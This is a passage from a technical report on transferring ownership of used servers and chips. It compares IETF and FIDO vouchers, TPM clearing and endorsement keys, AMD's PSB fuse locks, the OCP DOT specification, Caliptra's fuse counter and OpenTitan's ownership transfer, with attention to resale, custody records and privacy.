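Pritikin and colleagues acknowledge that resale through BRSKI requires a manufacturer "willing to authorize the transfer". A manufacturer could refuse because it dislikes the sale, has discontinued the product, or hasn't been paid the annual support fee. It could also refuse because of a false theft report. If A sold the switch and then reported it stolen, the new owner might notice nothing for years, until a main board repair forced a full reset and the switch could no longer join the network. The standard makes the manufacturer responsible for protecting legitimate owners from such claims but provides no procedure for settling them.

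They reply that vouchers are a poor tool for enforcing licence terms, because a device needs one only when it enrolls. This is reasonable for support fees, which fall due every year while the device keeps running, but not for resale, because that is when somebody resets the device and enrolls it again.

Each request also gives the manufacturer the device's serial number, the time, the registrar's internet address and some identity for the owner. The manufacturer can use these to follow a device from one owner to the next, by pseudonym or, if it authenticates its customers, by name. The request goes through the owner's registrar, where the owner can read it. It happens when a device joins a network rather than every time it starts, which limits how much the manufacturer learns about daily use, but the manufacturer still sees every transfer that goes through the MASA.

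If the manufacturer closes, buyers can't get new vouchers unless someone else can sign them. Pritikin and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that manufacturers deposit their signing keys with a third party, as software firms do with source code. They also expect specialist firms to offer signing services. A buyer can't tell from the device whether the manufacturer has deposited its keys.

### Resale without the manufacturer

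The standard also outlines a way for owners to take over the MASA's role, but leaves the details to future work. The owner would add a signing key to the ones the device trusts. A could then sign B's voucher, or a wholesaler could do so for many sellers.

A full factory reset removes the key A added, so B must still ask the manufacturer. A lighter reset keeps the key but might also leave A's secrets on the device. A could instead permanently replace the manufacturer's key, but if somebody then lost the new private key, the manufacturer might be unable to help.

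Richardson and Pan (2022) proposed a more complete solution in *Delegated Authority for Bootstrap Voucher Artifacts*. They list the manufacturer's approval of every transfer among the criticisms of the MASA, and one aim of their draft is to allow resale without specific approval. The MASA would issue A a delegation voucher, which allows A to sign vouchers for that switch. When A sells to B, A signs a voucher for B and encloses the delegation voucher. The switch doesn't recognise A's signature, so it checks the manufacturer's signature on the enclosed voucher to confirm that A may sign. A could also delegate to B, and B to C. A countdown in each voucher limits the number of further delegations.

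The result resembles a FIDO chain, except that the manufacturer has to grant the first delegation and can set the countdown to zero. C's registrar also has to find out that it should now ask B, because the device certificate still contains the manufacturer's address. The manufacturer could redirect C, but that restores the dependence the draft is meant to remove. Otherwise the switch has to store its delegation vouchers in memory that survives a factory reset, which Richardson and Pan consider the most difficult part.

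Delegation would also remove the design's main advantage as a custody record. Once A can sign for B, the sale can happen without the manufacturer's knowledge, which would leave a gap in its log. Pritikin and colleagues foresaw this problem for any chain of signing services and suggested a shared log that no single firm controls, but did not design one.

None of this is close to becoming a standard. Richardson and Pan's draft expired in January 2023, and that July the working group set it aside in favour of more urgent voucher documents. Unless someone takes it up again, the group will declare it dead after the new voucher format is published, which could be soon. The new format, now called *A Voucher Artifact for Onboarding Protocols* (2026), was in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication, by 6 November 2026. The version from July has a general extension mechanism but no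 delegation fields. Until the new format is published, the 2018 format remains in force. Like BRSKI, it is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track.

For resale, the IETF and FIDO designs differ mainly in who has to cooperate and who keeps the record:

| | IETF vouchers (BRSKI) | FIDO vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a sale? | The manufacturer, by refusing a voucher, unless the buyer can enroll the device by hand | The seller, by refusing to sign or by not keeping the necessary credentials |
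| Who sees it? | The manufacturer sees each request for a voucher, but may know owners only by pseudonym | Anyone who receives the voucher, including later buyers and the rendezvous server; the manufacturer need not |
| What history remains? | A central log of vouchers issued, which may be shortened and which only past and present owners can request | The keys of owners since the last normal onboarding, plus any old vouchers that somebody kept |

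## What clearing a TPM erases and what it leaves

Vouchers give a buyer control of a device but don't erase the keys the seller left in it. On a server, many of those keys are in the TPM, and the command TPM2_Clear removes them. The command leaves the endorsement key, which identifies the individual TPM and usually has a certificate from the TPM's manufacturer. A cleared TPM therefore holds none of the seller's secrets, but anyone who dealt with it before can still recognise it.

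### Seeds and hierarchies

Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) lists three parties that control a TPM: the machine's firmware, the owner, and a privacy administrator, who is often also the owner. Each has a password, an optional policy that can be used instead, and a family of keys called a hierarchy. The firmware uses the platform hierarchy, and the owner uses the storage hierarchy, which protects everyday secrets such as disk encryption keys. The privacy administrator controls the endorsement hierarchy, which contains the keys that identify the TPM.

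Each hierarchy starts from a primary seed, a large random number that the TPM stores permanently. To get a key, software gives the TPM a template that specifies the algorithm, the key length and the permitted uses. The TPM feeds the seed and the template into a key derivation function (KDF), which always produces the same output from the same inputs:

```
endorsement key  = KDF(endorsement seed, endorsement template)
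storage root key = KDF(storage seed, storage template)
```

Keys derived directly from a seed are primary keys. The TPM doesn't have to store them, because it can derive them again. TPM 2.0 supports many algorithms, and a chip with little permanent memory couldn't store an endorsement key for each one. The manufacturer can derive several endorsement keys at the factory, sign certificates for them, and ship the chip with only the seed. When the owner supplies a matching template, the TPM derives the key that the certificate describes.

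The TPM makes ordinary keys from fresh random numbers. It encrypts each key under a parent key and usually leaves the encrypted copy on the computer's disk. If the parent key is lost, nobody can decrypt the copy.

A seed should never leave the TPM, but the manufacturer may generate the endorsement seed outside the chip and inject it. This saves factory time and lets the manufacturer discard seeds that would make key generation slow. The TPM's identity is then unique only if the factory destroys its copy of the seed, because anyone with that copy could derive the same endorsement key.

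### What TPM2_Clear does

TPM2_Clear requires either the lockout password, which also unlocks a TPM after too many wrong guesses, or the platform password, which the firmware holds. The owner's password isn't enough. The platform password becomes blank at each restart, and the Trusted Computing Group expects the firmware to replace it with one that nobody can guess, so that software that starts later can't use it. Someone at the firmware's setup menu can usually still clear the TPM. A separate setting disables TPM2_Clear, but the firmware can re-enable it.

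A second-hand buyer can usually clear a TPM without the seller's passwords. A thief can do the same, so TPM2_Clear does not work as an anti-theft lock.

Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0 Library Part 3* (2025) lists the effects of the command. The main ones are:

- The TPM replaces the storage seed with a new random number. It can no longer derive the old storage root key, so every key encrypted beneath it is lost.
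- It changes the proof values of the storage and endorsement hierarchies. A proof value is a secret that lets the TPM recognise data it created earlier and handed to the computer for safekeeping.
- It deletes all keys in those two hierarchies from its memory, including any it had stored permanently.
- It blanks the owner, endorsement and lockout passwords and removes their policies.
- It deletes the memory indices (small named areas of permanent memory) that the owner created, and keeps those that the firmware created.
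- It sets its clock and its restart counters to zero.

An older copy of the reference code, in Android's source repository, also takes the new storage seed and both proof values from the random number generator.

Clearing a TPM doesn't change its endorsement seed, so the TPM derives the same endorsement key if the new owner supplies the template the factory used. The factory certificate normally survives too. Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) doesn't require manufacturers to store certificates in the TPM, but those who do must put them in the kind of index that firmware creates, which TPM2_Clear doesn't delete.

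Clearing a TPM makes ordinary keys in the endorsement hierarchy unusable, because it changes the proof value that the TPM uses to protect them. The Trusted Computing Group added this rule so that a new owner can't misuse keys that the previous owner created. But the rule doesn't cover primary keys. Suppose firm A made its server's attestation key a primary key in the endorsement hierarchy and issued a certificate for it. Firm B could buy the server, clear it, supply A's template and get the same key back. Unless the template included a condition that B couldn't meet, B could use the key to pose as A's server until A revoked the certificate.

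Clearing a TPM can also make a FIDO voucher unusable. A device may keep its FIDO credentials in the TPM, and TPM2_Clear deletes them if they are in the storage hierarchy or in an index that the owner created. The device can then no longer check the voucher. A seller who plans to hand over a voucher should find out where the credentials are before clearing the TPM.

### Changing the endorsement seed

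A different command, TPM2_ChangeEPS, replaces the endorsement seed. The TPM then derives a different endorsement key from the same template, and the factory certificate no longer matches any key the TPM can produce. The Trusted Computing Group advises "extreme caution". The command requires platform authorisation, so in practice an owner can use it only if the firmware offers it.

TPM2_ChangeEPS does not replace clearing, because it leaves the storage hierarchy unchanged. A seller who ran only this command would destroy the TPM's certified identity and still pass the secrets protected by that hierarchy to the buyer.

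| Item | After TPM2_Clear | After TPM2_ChangeEPS |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement seed | Same | New |
| Factory endorsement key | TPM can derive it again | Lost |
| Factory certificate | Stays if the factory stored it as the draft profile requires | May stay, but matches no key |
| Other primary keys in the endorsement hierarchy | TPM can derive them again | Lost |
| Ordinary keys in the endorsement hierarchy | Lost | Lost |
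| Storage seed and all keys that depend on it | Lost | Stay |
| Owner and lockout passwords | Blank | Stay |
| Endorsement password | Blank | Blank |
| Indices the owner created | Deleted | Stay |
| Platform seed, keys and indices | Stay | Stay |

A TPM with a changed endorsement seed is still genuine hardware, but it has lost the usual evidence of that. The Trusted Computing Group's partial remedy is to have a key in the platform hierarchy certify the new endorsement key, which preserves a chain of trust across the change. This helps only a checker who already has reason to trust the platform key. Some manufacturers may also be able to recognise their own TPMs in the field, using a secret that only they know, and issue new certificates.

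Somebody could therefore use the command to disguise a machine as a new one on a network that only keeps a record of endorsement keys, but a network that also requires a manufacturer's certificate would reject the machine.

### Enrolling a cleared TPM

Suppose firm C has bought A's old server from B and cleared the TPM. C sets new passwords and wants the TPM to sign attestations for C's network. The endorsement key normally can't sign them, because the default type can only decrypt. C therefore has the TPM generate a new attestation key, and then needs proof that this key is in the same chip as the endorsement key. The usual procedure is credential activation, which Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) sums up in four steps:

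1. The server sends C's certificate service the public half of the attestation key, along with the endorsement certificate.
2. The service checks that the endorsement certificate leads back to a TPM manufacturer it trusts. It then sends an encrypted random challenge.
3. The TPM decrypts the challenge with the command TPM2_ActivateCredential, and the server returns the answer.
4. If the answer is right, the service issues a certificate for the attestation key.

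The proof depends on how the service encrypts the challenge. It first computes the attestation key's Name, a hash of the public key and its properties. With "+" again meaning that two items are joined end to end, it then computes:

```
secret  = random number, sent encrypted with the endorsement public key
enc_key = KDF(secret, Name)
mac_key = KDF(secret)
box     = encrypt(enc_key, challenge)
seal    = HMAC(mac_key, box + Name)
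```

Only the TPM with the matching endorsement key can recover the secret. That TPM recomputes the seal using the Name of the attestation key loaded in it, and returns the challenge only if the result matches the seal it received. If an attacker substitutes another key, or the same key with different properties, the Name changes and the command fails. The service should also check that the attestation key's properties prevent it from leaving the chip, or a copy could exist in software.

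C now knows that the attestation key is in a genuine TPM. If A supplies a list of its endorsement keys, C can also check that A used this TPM. C can't tell from this exchange whether the TPM is still in its original server, but platform certificates can be used to check that.

Credential activation also doesn't reveal which firmware version the TPM runs, and a second-hand server may have missed years of updates. The Trusted Computing Group's 2025 guidance adds a variant that reveals the version. The service encrypts a temporary HMAC key to the endorsement key, and the TPM uses the HMAC key to authenticate a statement containing the attestation key's Name and the TPM's firmware version. This variant needs no more network messages than the original.

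### When the TPM moves or fails

Some TPMs are discrete chips, usually on the motherboard. The seeds are inside the chip, so the identity moves with it. If a repairer replaces the chip or the board it's on, A's server comes back with a different endorsement key, and A has to register the server again. The old board still carries the identity that A's records attach to the server, even if the repair depot repairs and sells it.

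An integrated TPM runs in a protected part of the processor package rather than on its own chip, so replacing the processor removes the TPM. Replacing the motherboard may also remove the TPM's identity, because the Trusted Computing Group lets a TPM keep its seeds in external memory if it protects them adequately. In such a design, the identity could depend on both the processor and a memory chip on the board. A TPM that starts up without an endorsement seed creates one, but the new seed has no factory certificate. A used processor or board may therefore come without its certified TPM identity.

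A TPM can also fail while its owner's secrets are still inside. After a failed self-test, it rejects every command except two that report its condition. A restart ends this state, but if the fault persists, the next self-test will also fail and the owner can't clear the TPM before returning it.

Most owners immediately lose access to the disk. If the disk's encryption key depends on a key in the storage hierarchy, clearing, replacing or breaking the TPM makes the disk unreadable to anyone without a separate recovery key. This is useful in a sale because the buyer gets a working machine but not the seller's files. However, the encrypted files are still on the disk, and a recovery key that the seller saved or printed still opens them. In a repair, owners can lose their own data this way, so they need to have the recovery key stored somewhere other than the machine before the work begins.

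The Trusted Computing Group asks that a firmware update preserve the TPM's seeds, passwords, indices and stored keys. If the update changes how the TPM derives keys, the TPM must still produce the endorsement keys that the manufacturer certified, but other primary keys may change.

The exception is the firmware-limited endorsement key, a newer, optional type that changes whenever the TPM's firmware changes. The TPM's bootloader certifies the new key. An asset register that identified machines by this key would list every updated TPM as a new one. The draft PC profile doesn't require TPMs to support such keys.

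### Recognising a machine after it is sold

Clearing a TPM doesn't change its endorsement key, so a firm that records the key of every server it buys can recognise a stolen one later, even if the thief has also replaced the disks. Where the firmware allows it, the thief can change the endorsement seed to get a new key, but can't get a manufacturer's certificate for that key. A list of stolen endorsement keys helps only if whoever next enrolls the machine checks the list.

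Like the device key in FIDO, the endorsement key lets an outside service link successive owners. The service may then attach an earlier owner's history to a later owner, or learn from the later owner's purchase that the earlier owner is selling equipment.

The TPM's designers anticipated part of this problem, which is why the endorsement hierarchy has its own password and can be disabled separately. Credential activation also has a private mode, in which the server sends its endorsement certificate along with several genuine certificates from other TPMs, and the service encrypts the same challenge to all of them. A correct answer shows that one of those TPMs is present, but not which one. This is enough for a public service that only needs to know that the hardware is genuine, but not for a firm that is enrolling its own servers and needs to know which machine is which.

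These controls don't hide the factory certificate. Under the draft PC profile, the index that contains it has a blank password, so any software that can send commands to the TPM can read it. Turning off the endorsement hierarchy doesn't prevent this, because the index belongs to the platform. The certificate contains the endorsement public key, which is enough to identify the TPM. Reading the certificate provides weaker evidence of identity than credential activation, because a computer could present a certificate copied from elsewhere, but it may be enough for tracking.

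### Bans that a buyer inherits

A service that bans a machine by its endorsement key also bans whoever buys the machine next. This is most likely to happen with computer games. Because a banned cheater can open another account, publishers sometimes ban the hardware, using identifiers such as serial numbers and network addresses. Many of these are easy to fake, unlike a certified endorsement key.

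In April 2026, John J asked Microsoft's help forum how to change a computer's hardware identifier (*How to I change my HWID?*, 2026). A game that uses Easy Anti-Cheat software had banned the machine, and John J wanted to sell it without harming the new owner. A volunteer adviser answered that the identifier was fixed in the motherboard and that only a new board or a new computer would help. Neither of them mentioned the TPM, so the exchange is evidence that a hardware ban could pass to a buyer, but not that the ban was tied to an endorsement key.

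Major games use TPMs. Valorant began requiring one on Windows 11 in September 2021, GINX TV reported at the time. Epic Games has announced a TPM requirement for Fortnite and estimates that about 95% of the game's PC players have computers that meet the Windows 11 standard. Activision requires a TPM for Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 and Warzone and, according to Techopedia, uses Microsoft's systems to check the results remotely.

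A gaming platform can require a TPM without keeping a ban list of TPMs, though. *Windows Security Requirements FAQ*, from the competitive gaming platform FACEIT, says that FACEIT's software uses attestation to confirm that the computer started cleanly. The FAQ describes no bans by endorsement key. Trusted Computing Group's *Using a TPM to bolster anti-cheat measures in gaming* says that TPMs "could" stop banned players from disguising their hardware.

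The claim that publishers already use TPMs to enforce bans comes from outside observers. Digital Trends inferred that hardware bans were the one direct use of a TPM for anti-cheat software. In *Yes for DRM*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, excors (2025) suggested that Valorant uses the TPM mainly as an identifier that is hard to fake. Both inferences are consistent with how TPMs work. Some second-hand buyers may plausibly have inherited a ban through a TPM, but neither source documents a case.

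If publishers keep such lists, the bans would probably hurt unsuspecting buyers more than determined cheaters. A buyer who doesn't know about a ban has no reason to replace the TPM. As excors pointed out, a player with a replaceable TPM chip can fit a new one after each ban. FACEIT reports that 20 of the players it caught in one three-month period used cheating devices that cost around $4,500, and people who spend that much can presumably afford another TPM.

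Clearing the TPM wouldn't help someone who bought a banned player's computer, because the TPM would regenerate the same endorsement key. The game publisher couldn't sensibly lift a ban whenever it saw signs of a recent clear, such as a TPM clock that had restarted from zero, because the banned player can clear the TPM too. The publisher would need evidence of the sale from outside the machine, or would have to let hardware bans expire.

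## Owner keys in the chip's root of trust

Clearing a TPM removes the seller's secrets but doesn't change whose firmware the machine will run. The root of trust controls which firmware runs by checking the firmware's signature against a public key it already holds. Manufacturers usually sign the firmware. A large buyer may want the chip to require the buyer's signature as well, so that nobody can load firmware the buyer hasn't approved. If that machine is resold, the chip will reject the new owner's firmware until somebody replaces the original buyer's key.

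### Keys burned into fuses

Nobody can replace a key stored in fuses. AMD's Platform Secure Boot (PSB) shows how this affects the market for used parts, although its key belongs to the server maker, not the buyer.

AMD sells its server processors unlocked. The company told the server news site ServeTheHome in 2020 that a motherboard with Platform Secure Boot (PSB) enabled sets one-time fuses in the processor, which bind it to the server maker's firmware-signing key. The processor then works only in motherboards that use the same key. *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024), a study by the security firm IOActive, reports that the fuses are set automatically the first time the machine starts. They hold identifiers for the platform's maker and model, the revision of the signing key, a bit that turns PSB on, and a bit that makes the settings permanent. They don't identify the owner, who may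 never learn that the lock exists.

ServeTheHome found the lock in 2018, when an EPYC processor it had tried in a Dell server stopped working in its other test machines. Processors that had never been in the Dell could be swapped between Supermicro and Tyan systems. Lenovo later confirmed it uses PSB too, according to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs*, so a processor locked to Dell won't run in a Lenovo server either.

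The lock causes no problem for a firm that resells the whole server, but it hurts recyclers, who often take cloud companies' servers apart because the complete machines wouldn't work in many other buildings. Nobody can tell by looking at a processor whether its fuses have been blown. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* pointed out that each processor would have to travel with a record of the machine it came from, and that the trade kept no such records. Even knowing the server maker might not be enough, since one maker could in theory use a different key for each large customer.

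Dell told ServeTheHome that moving a processor to another maker's server was a "rather limited use case" and that it preferred to err on the side of security. Locking the processor does add security, because an attacker who rewrites the motherboard's firmware can't get the processor to run it. But the lock can go on the motherboard instead. HPE told ServeTheHome that it fuses its key into the management chip on its boards and leaves the processors unlocked. An HPE board still accepts only HPE firmware, but the processor can go into any compatible server.

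In April 2026, the reseller IT Creations advertised a new 24-core EPYC as "vendor unlocked". TechRadar's *One of AMD's most powerful CPUs gets a 60 percent price cut* warned that buyers of a discounted 192-core model could unknowingly get a locked one. Traders evidently take the risk seriously, but neither page shows how many processors buyers have been unable to use because of the lock.

An unlocked (unfused) processor can also cause trouble in a Lenovo server that expects a fused one. Lenovo's *FQXSFPU4073G* describes the warning the server displays. Lenovo first suggests reinstalling the original processor, which doesn't help if that processor has failed.

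ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen CPUs with AMD PSB the Video* proposes letting recyclers release a processor from its vendor lock, perhaps by blowing all its remaining fuses. The processor could then run in any machine with PSB turned off, but could never use PSB again.

### Removable owner keys

The Open Compute Project's Device Ownership Transfer (DOT) specification, by the NVIDIA engineers Hillier and Zhang, keeps the owner's signature on firmware but lets owners remove their keys. If the manufacturer also signs the firmware, the owner's signature is added to the manufacturer's.

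Each owner has two key pairs. The firmware key, which the specification calls the Code Authentication Key, signs firmware. The lock key, or Locking Authorization Key, signs commands that change or release the chip. The chip stores only the public halves. It can be in four states:

- **Uninitialized:** the chip has no owner key and relies on the manufacturer's signature.
- **Volatile:** the chip has the owner's firmware key but forgets it when the power goes off.
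- **Locked:** the chip keeps both public keys when the power goes off, and runs only firmware that the owner has signed.
- **Disabled:** the chip keeps the lock key but has no firmware key. It relies on the manufacturer's signature, and nobody else can install a firmware key.

Six commands do most of the work:

| Command | Effect | Who must sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Install | Uninitialized to volatile | Nobody |
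| Lock | Volatile to locked | Holder of the lock key now going in |
| Rotate | Replaces the firmware key, chip stays locked | Holder of the lock key |
| Disable | Uninitialized to disabled | Holder of the lock key now going in |
| Unlock | Locked to volatile, or disabled to uninitialized | Holder of the lock key |
| Override | Locked or disabled to uninitialized | Manufacturer |

Volatile ownership suits a cloud company whose systems can reinstall the owner key after every power cut and use attestation to check that it's present. Locking suits an owner without those systems, or one who ships machines to places where strangers might tamper with them. Disabling ownership suits an owner who is content with the manufacturer's firmware but doesn't want anyone else to claim the chip.

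Suppose firm A has locked an accelerator and wants to sell it to reseller B. A releases it like this:

1. A's software asks the chip for a challenge, usually through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration. The chip returns a fresh random number.
2. A signs the number with its private lock key, which can stay on an offline machine.
3. The chip checks the signature with the public lock key. If it matches, the chip erases the lock key and moves the firmware key into temporary memory.
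4. A switches the power off. The chip forgets the firmware key and is uninitialized.

B can now install its own keys, or sell the accelerator to firm C without changing it. A doesn't need to know who will end up with it.

The two keys can also belong to different firms. Hillier and Zhang suggest that a tenant could hold the firmware key while the hardware's owner holds the lock key. The same arrangement could suit a lease, because the leasing company could take the accelerator back when the lease ends without needing a signature from the customer. The manufacturer would have to sign the firmware component that handles DOT commands, since otherwise the customer could change it.

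### Trust on first use

Earlier proposals at the Open Compute Project required the current owner to authorise the next one. Hillier and Zhang dropped this requirement because it would be too much work for the largest data-centre operators, especially when equipment first arrives and when it leaves. CHIPS Alliance likewise argues that the previous and new owners of a refurbished server shouldn't have to exchange anything. An owner might, for example, be selling ten thousand accelerators through an auction without yet knowing the buyers or their keys.

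In DOT, the owner authorises only the chip's return to the uninitialized state. The chip then accepts the first key anyone installs, a model called trust on first use. The chip can change owners in this state because it still checks for the manufacturer's signature, if the manufacturer uses one.

Someone who intercepts the accelerator on its way to C can install and lock in their own keys. C then receives a chip that rejects C's firmware, or one that runs firmware the attacker has signed. If the chip also requires the manufacturer's signature, the attacker can't write new firmware but can still lock C out. A hacked management controller or a malicious tenant could do the same to an unclaimed chip in C's own building. Hillier and Zhang accept this risk, relying on attestation to reveal an attack and on recovery procedures to undo it. They recommend that attestations include the chip's DOT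 state, both public keys and the key that approved the running firmware. C can therefore detect the attack if it checks the attestation before using the accelerator.

The change removes the signature that would have identified the buyer in a custody record. Each entry in a FIDO voucher contains the next owner's key, whereas a DOT unlock is only a signature on a random number. That signature doesn't identify the buyer, and the specification doesn't require the chip to keep it. An attestation of the DOT state therefore can't show whether an uninitialized accelerator came straight from the factory, was properly released by a fifth owner, or was stolen before anyone had locked it.

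Locking makes theft less rewarding because the thief can't install new keys. But the lock only controls which firmware runs and doesn't restrict who can use the hardware. A stolen accelerator in the disabled state runs the manufacturer's ordinary firmware for anyone who plugs it in, and a locked one presumably still runs whatever signed firmware was on it when it was stolen.

### Unlock signatures that work more than once

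When locking a chip, the owner chooses which of three kinds of challenge the chip will issue later. The signature on the lock command covers this choice, so nobody can change it without detection.

| Challenge | What one signature can unlock |
|---|---|
| Fresh random number | One chip, once |
| Fixed identifier, unique to the chip | That chip, whenever it has the same lock key |
| Fixed value | Potentially every chip with the same lock key and value |

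The weaker options save work. With fixed identifiers, A can sign releases for a whole hall of accelerators in one session at an offline machine, months before anyone unplugs them. With a fixed value, one signature could cover the whole fleet, but if the file containing it leaked, anyone who obtained it could release every accelerator A owns.

These signatures stop working once a new owner installs a different lock key, so they mostly endanger the owner who chose the weaker option. They could even help resale. When a loan begins, a lender could ask A to deposit a signed release for each accelerator, then use the releases if A goes bankrupt and its staff and keys disappear. The releases would work as long as A didn't later switch to another lock key. Hillier and Zhang don't discuss such deposits, but the fixed identifier makes them possible.

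### Resetting the minimum firmware version

Chips often refuse firmware below a certain security version so an attacker can't reinstall an old release with a known flaw. In DOT, the owner controls this minimum, and a change of owner resets it to the manufacturer's baseline. Hillier and Zhang want each owner to be able to set a different policy, and returned devices to reach the repair depot in a uniform condition.

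The reset helps a buyer whose software works only with an older release. It also re-exposes the accelerator to any flaw that A had blocked by raising the minimum above the baseline. Suppose the baseline is version 8, which has a known flaw, and A had required version 12. After A unlocks the chip and before C installs the firmware key, anyone with access to the accelerator can load version 8. C can set a new minimum when installing the key, and should do so before connecting the accelerator to anything important. If the manufacturer keeps its baseline up to date, the gap between the baseline and A's minimum is small.

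### Lost keys and the manufacturer's override

Because owners lose keys and technicians send back broken devices without unlocking them first, DOT has an override that lets the manufacturer reset a locked or disabled chip to the uninitialized state without the owner's consent. It works like an ordinary unlock, except that the manufacturer signs the challenge with its own key and that the challenge is always a fresh random number. Hillier and Zhang intend it only for returns and repair.

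The override gives the manufacturer some of the power over resale that DOT otherwise removes. If a liquidator sells B a pallet of locked accelerators and nobody can find the lock key, only the manufacturer can unlock them, and it can refuse, as it can with an IETF voucher. The specification includes no guidance on what proof of purchase the manufacturer should require or whether it should keep a log. A log linking each override to the chip's device key would be useful in a custody record because it would show where the previous owner's signature is missing.

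An owner who doesn't trust the manufacturer can turn the override off while locking the chip, if the manufacturer offers that option. If the owner then loses the lock key, nobody can unlock the device, and Hillier and Zhang warn that the owner may have to bear the cost.

### Caliptra's fuse counter

Caliptra's version of DOT has to remember whether a chip is locked, and to whom, without any secure rewritable memory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes how it does this with ordinary flash memory and a row of fuses. The chip burns one fuse each time it locks or unlocks. If *n* is the number of burned fuses, an even *n* means the chip is unlocked and an odd *n* means it is locked or disabled. Where the keys are stored, the chip protects them with a code that depends on *n*:

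```
record   = firmware key + lock key + other data
seal_key = KDF(secret unique to this chip, n)
seal     = HMAC(seal_key, record)
```

To lock an unused chip, A installs the keys and sends a signed lock command. The chip writes the record to flash, sealed for *n* = 1. On the next start, it checks the record and burns the first fuse. On every later start, it recomputes the seal, reads A's firmware key from the record and requires firmware signed by A. When A unlocks the chip, the chip burns a second fuse and erases the record.

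An attacker can read or overwrite the flash but can't forge a seal without the chip's secret. Copying a record from another accelerator fails because the other chip has a different secret. A also can't take the accelerator back by restoring its old record after B has locked the chip, because *n* is now 3 and the old seal was for 1.

The number of fuses limits the number of transfers. Each full ownership uses one fuse to lock and one to unlock, so a chip with *N* fuses allows *N*/2 full ownerships. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* gives 256 fuses as the default in its reference design, enough for 128 full ownerships, and recommends at least 64, enough for 32. (The main document gives 256 changes for 128 fuses, which contradicts its own rule of one fuse per change.) Once the fuses are used up, the chip still works, but its next owner can use only volatile ownership.

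Few accelerators will have 32 owners, but key rotation uses up the fuses faster. CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format* has the chip burn two fuses each time an owner rotates its key through a firmware update, so *N*/2 − *r* full ownerships remain after *r* rotations. An owner who rotated the key every month for five years would use 120 fuses on rotation, leaving 68 of the original 128 ownerships, including that owner's own. On a chip with 64 fuses, the same owner could rotate the key only 31 times while keeping one fuse for the final unlock. A buyer who wants to lock the chip should therefore ask how many fuses are left.

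A status command in CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* returns the number of burned fuses, though only on platforms that enable the recovery service. If B sells an accelerator as new and the count is 6, somebody has locked it before. But the count doesn't show who did it or when, and three ownerships give the same count as one ownership with two rotations. Volatile owners don't burn fuses, so a count of zero doesn't prove that an accelerator is new.

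Even an honest sale can go wrong if the power fails while the chip is unlocking, because the record in flash may no longer match the fuses. The chip then needs a backup record or the manufacturer's override key, which CHIPS Alliance makes optional, so some chips may not have one. Caliptra also has a permanent fuse field for an owner's key, and an unlocked chip falls back to any key stored there. If A filled in that field, the chip will still use A's key after it is unlocked through DOT, so buyers should check that the field is blank.

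CHIPS Alliance's instructions for the override put the manufacturer's private key on the server's management controller. That might be acceptable on a bench in the manufacturer's own depot, but if the key leaked from a controller anywhere else, whoever obtained it could release every chip that trusts it.

### Naming the next owner in OpenTitan

OpenTitan's current draft protocol lets an owner unlock a chip for anyone, which resembles DOT's approach, or only for a named next owner, an option DOT leaves out. The project intends transfers to work without help or interference from the chip's manufacturer.

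Each owner has an owner key, which signs a configuration file listing the owner's other keys and settings. An unlock key authorises the release of the chip, an activate key completes a takeover, and application keys sign firmware. The owner key can stay offline, since everyday commands don't need it. In an endorsed transfer from A to B, the steps are:

1. B sends A the public half of its owner key.
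2. A signs an unlock command with its unlock key. The command contains part of the chip's identifier, B's public key and a random number that the chip issued earlier. After a restart, the chip checks the command, stores a fingerprint of B's key and issues a new random number.
3. A ships the chip. Someone who steals it on the way can't claim it, because the stolen chip accepts a configuration only from the owner whose key matches the fingerprint.
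4. B writes its configuration, signed with its owner key, into a spare page of memory. The chip restarts and checks it.
5. B loads its firmware into the unused half of the flash and restarts. If the firmware doesn't work, the chip starts A's firmware from the other half, and B can try again.
6. B signs an activate command that contains the new random number. The chip makes B's configuration the current one and locks itself to B.

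Until the last step, the chip belongs to A, who can cancel the transfer with another signed command. The draft lists erasing A's half of the flash as part of activation but marks the setting that requests this as unimplemented, so A should wipe anything secret before shipping.

The signed command from step 2 would be good evidence for a custody record, because it links A's key, B's key and one chip. The chip keeps only the fingerprint, so A or B would have to save the command. A separate record would still be needed to show which firms the keys belong to. If B is a broker who later unlocks the chip for anyone, the custody record ends with B.

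Endorsement requires the seller to do the work that Hillier and Zhang wanted to avoid. The seller has to collect a key from the buyer and sign a command for each chip, then sign again if the buyer loses its private key before the accelerator arrives. This would be a nuisance for a pallet sold at auction, but for a few valuable accelerators going to a known customer, endorsement would remove the risk that someone in the delivery chain claims them first.

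An owner can also prevent sales by choosing an update mode that allows only the current owner to change the configuration. This protects against a stolen unlock key, but A would have to restore the open mode before selling. If A went out of business first, the buyer's chip would remain locked to a defunct firm.

*Ownership Transfer*, part of OpenTitan's security specification, describes a different design in which the manufacturer can endorse a new owner but can't unlock a locked chip. This protects owners from the manufacturer, but it also means the manufacturer can't unlock the chip for an owner who has lost the keys. The design also numbers owners in sequence. One option is to mix a digest of the previous owner's record into the integrity key that protects the new owner's record. That key would then depend on the whole chain of owners, but only the chip's early startup code could use it,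 so an outside buyer couldn't read the chain from it.

### What happens to the device's identity

None of these transfers replaces the key that identifies the chip. A can hand over all control of an accelerator's firmware, and the manufacturer will still recognise the accelerator by its device certificate. The schemes differ in whether the new owner also gets a fresh identity of its own:

| | Who controls the firmware after a sale | Identity that stays | Identity that a new owner can refresh |
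|---|---|---|---|
| AMD PSB | The same server maker | PSB doesn't provide one | PSB doesn't provide one |
| DOT specification | The new owner, after installing a key | Left to the chip's designer | Left to the chip's designer |
| DOT in Caliptra | The new owner, after installing a key | Factory identity (IDevID) | LDevID, while spare fuses last |
| OpenTitan | The new owner, after activation | Creator identity | Owner identity, new at each transfer |

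Under OpenTitan's security specification, the chip derives each owner identity from a new random secret. An unlocked chip attests that it is unlocked, so it doesn't appear to belong to the previous owner while it's in transit.

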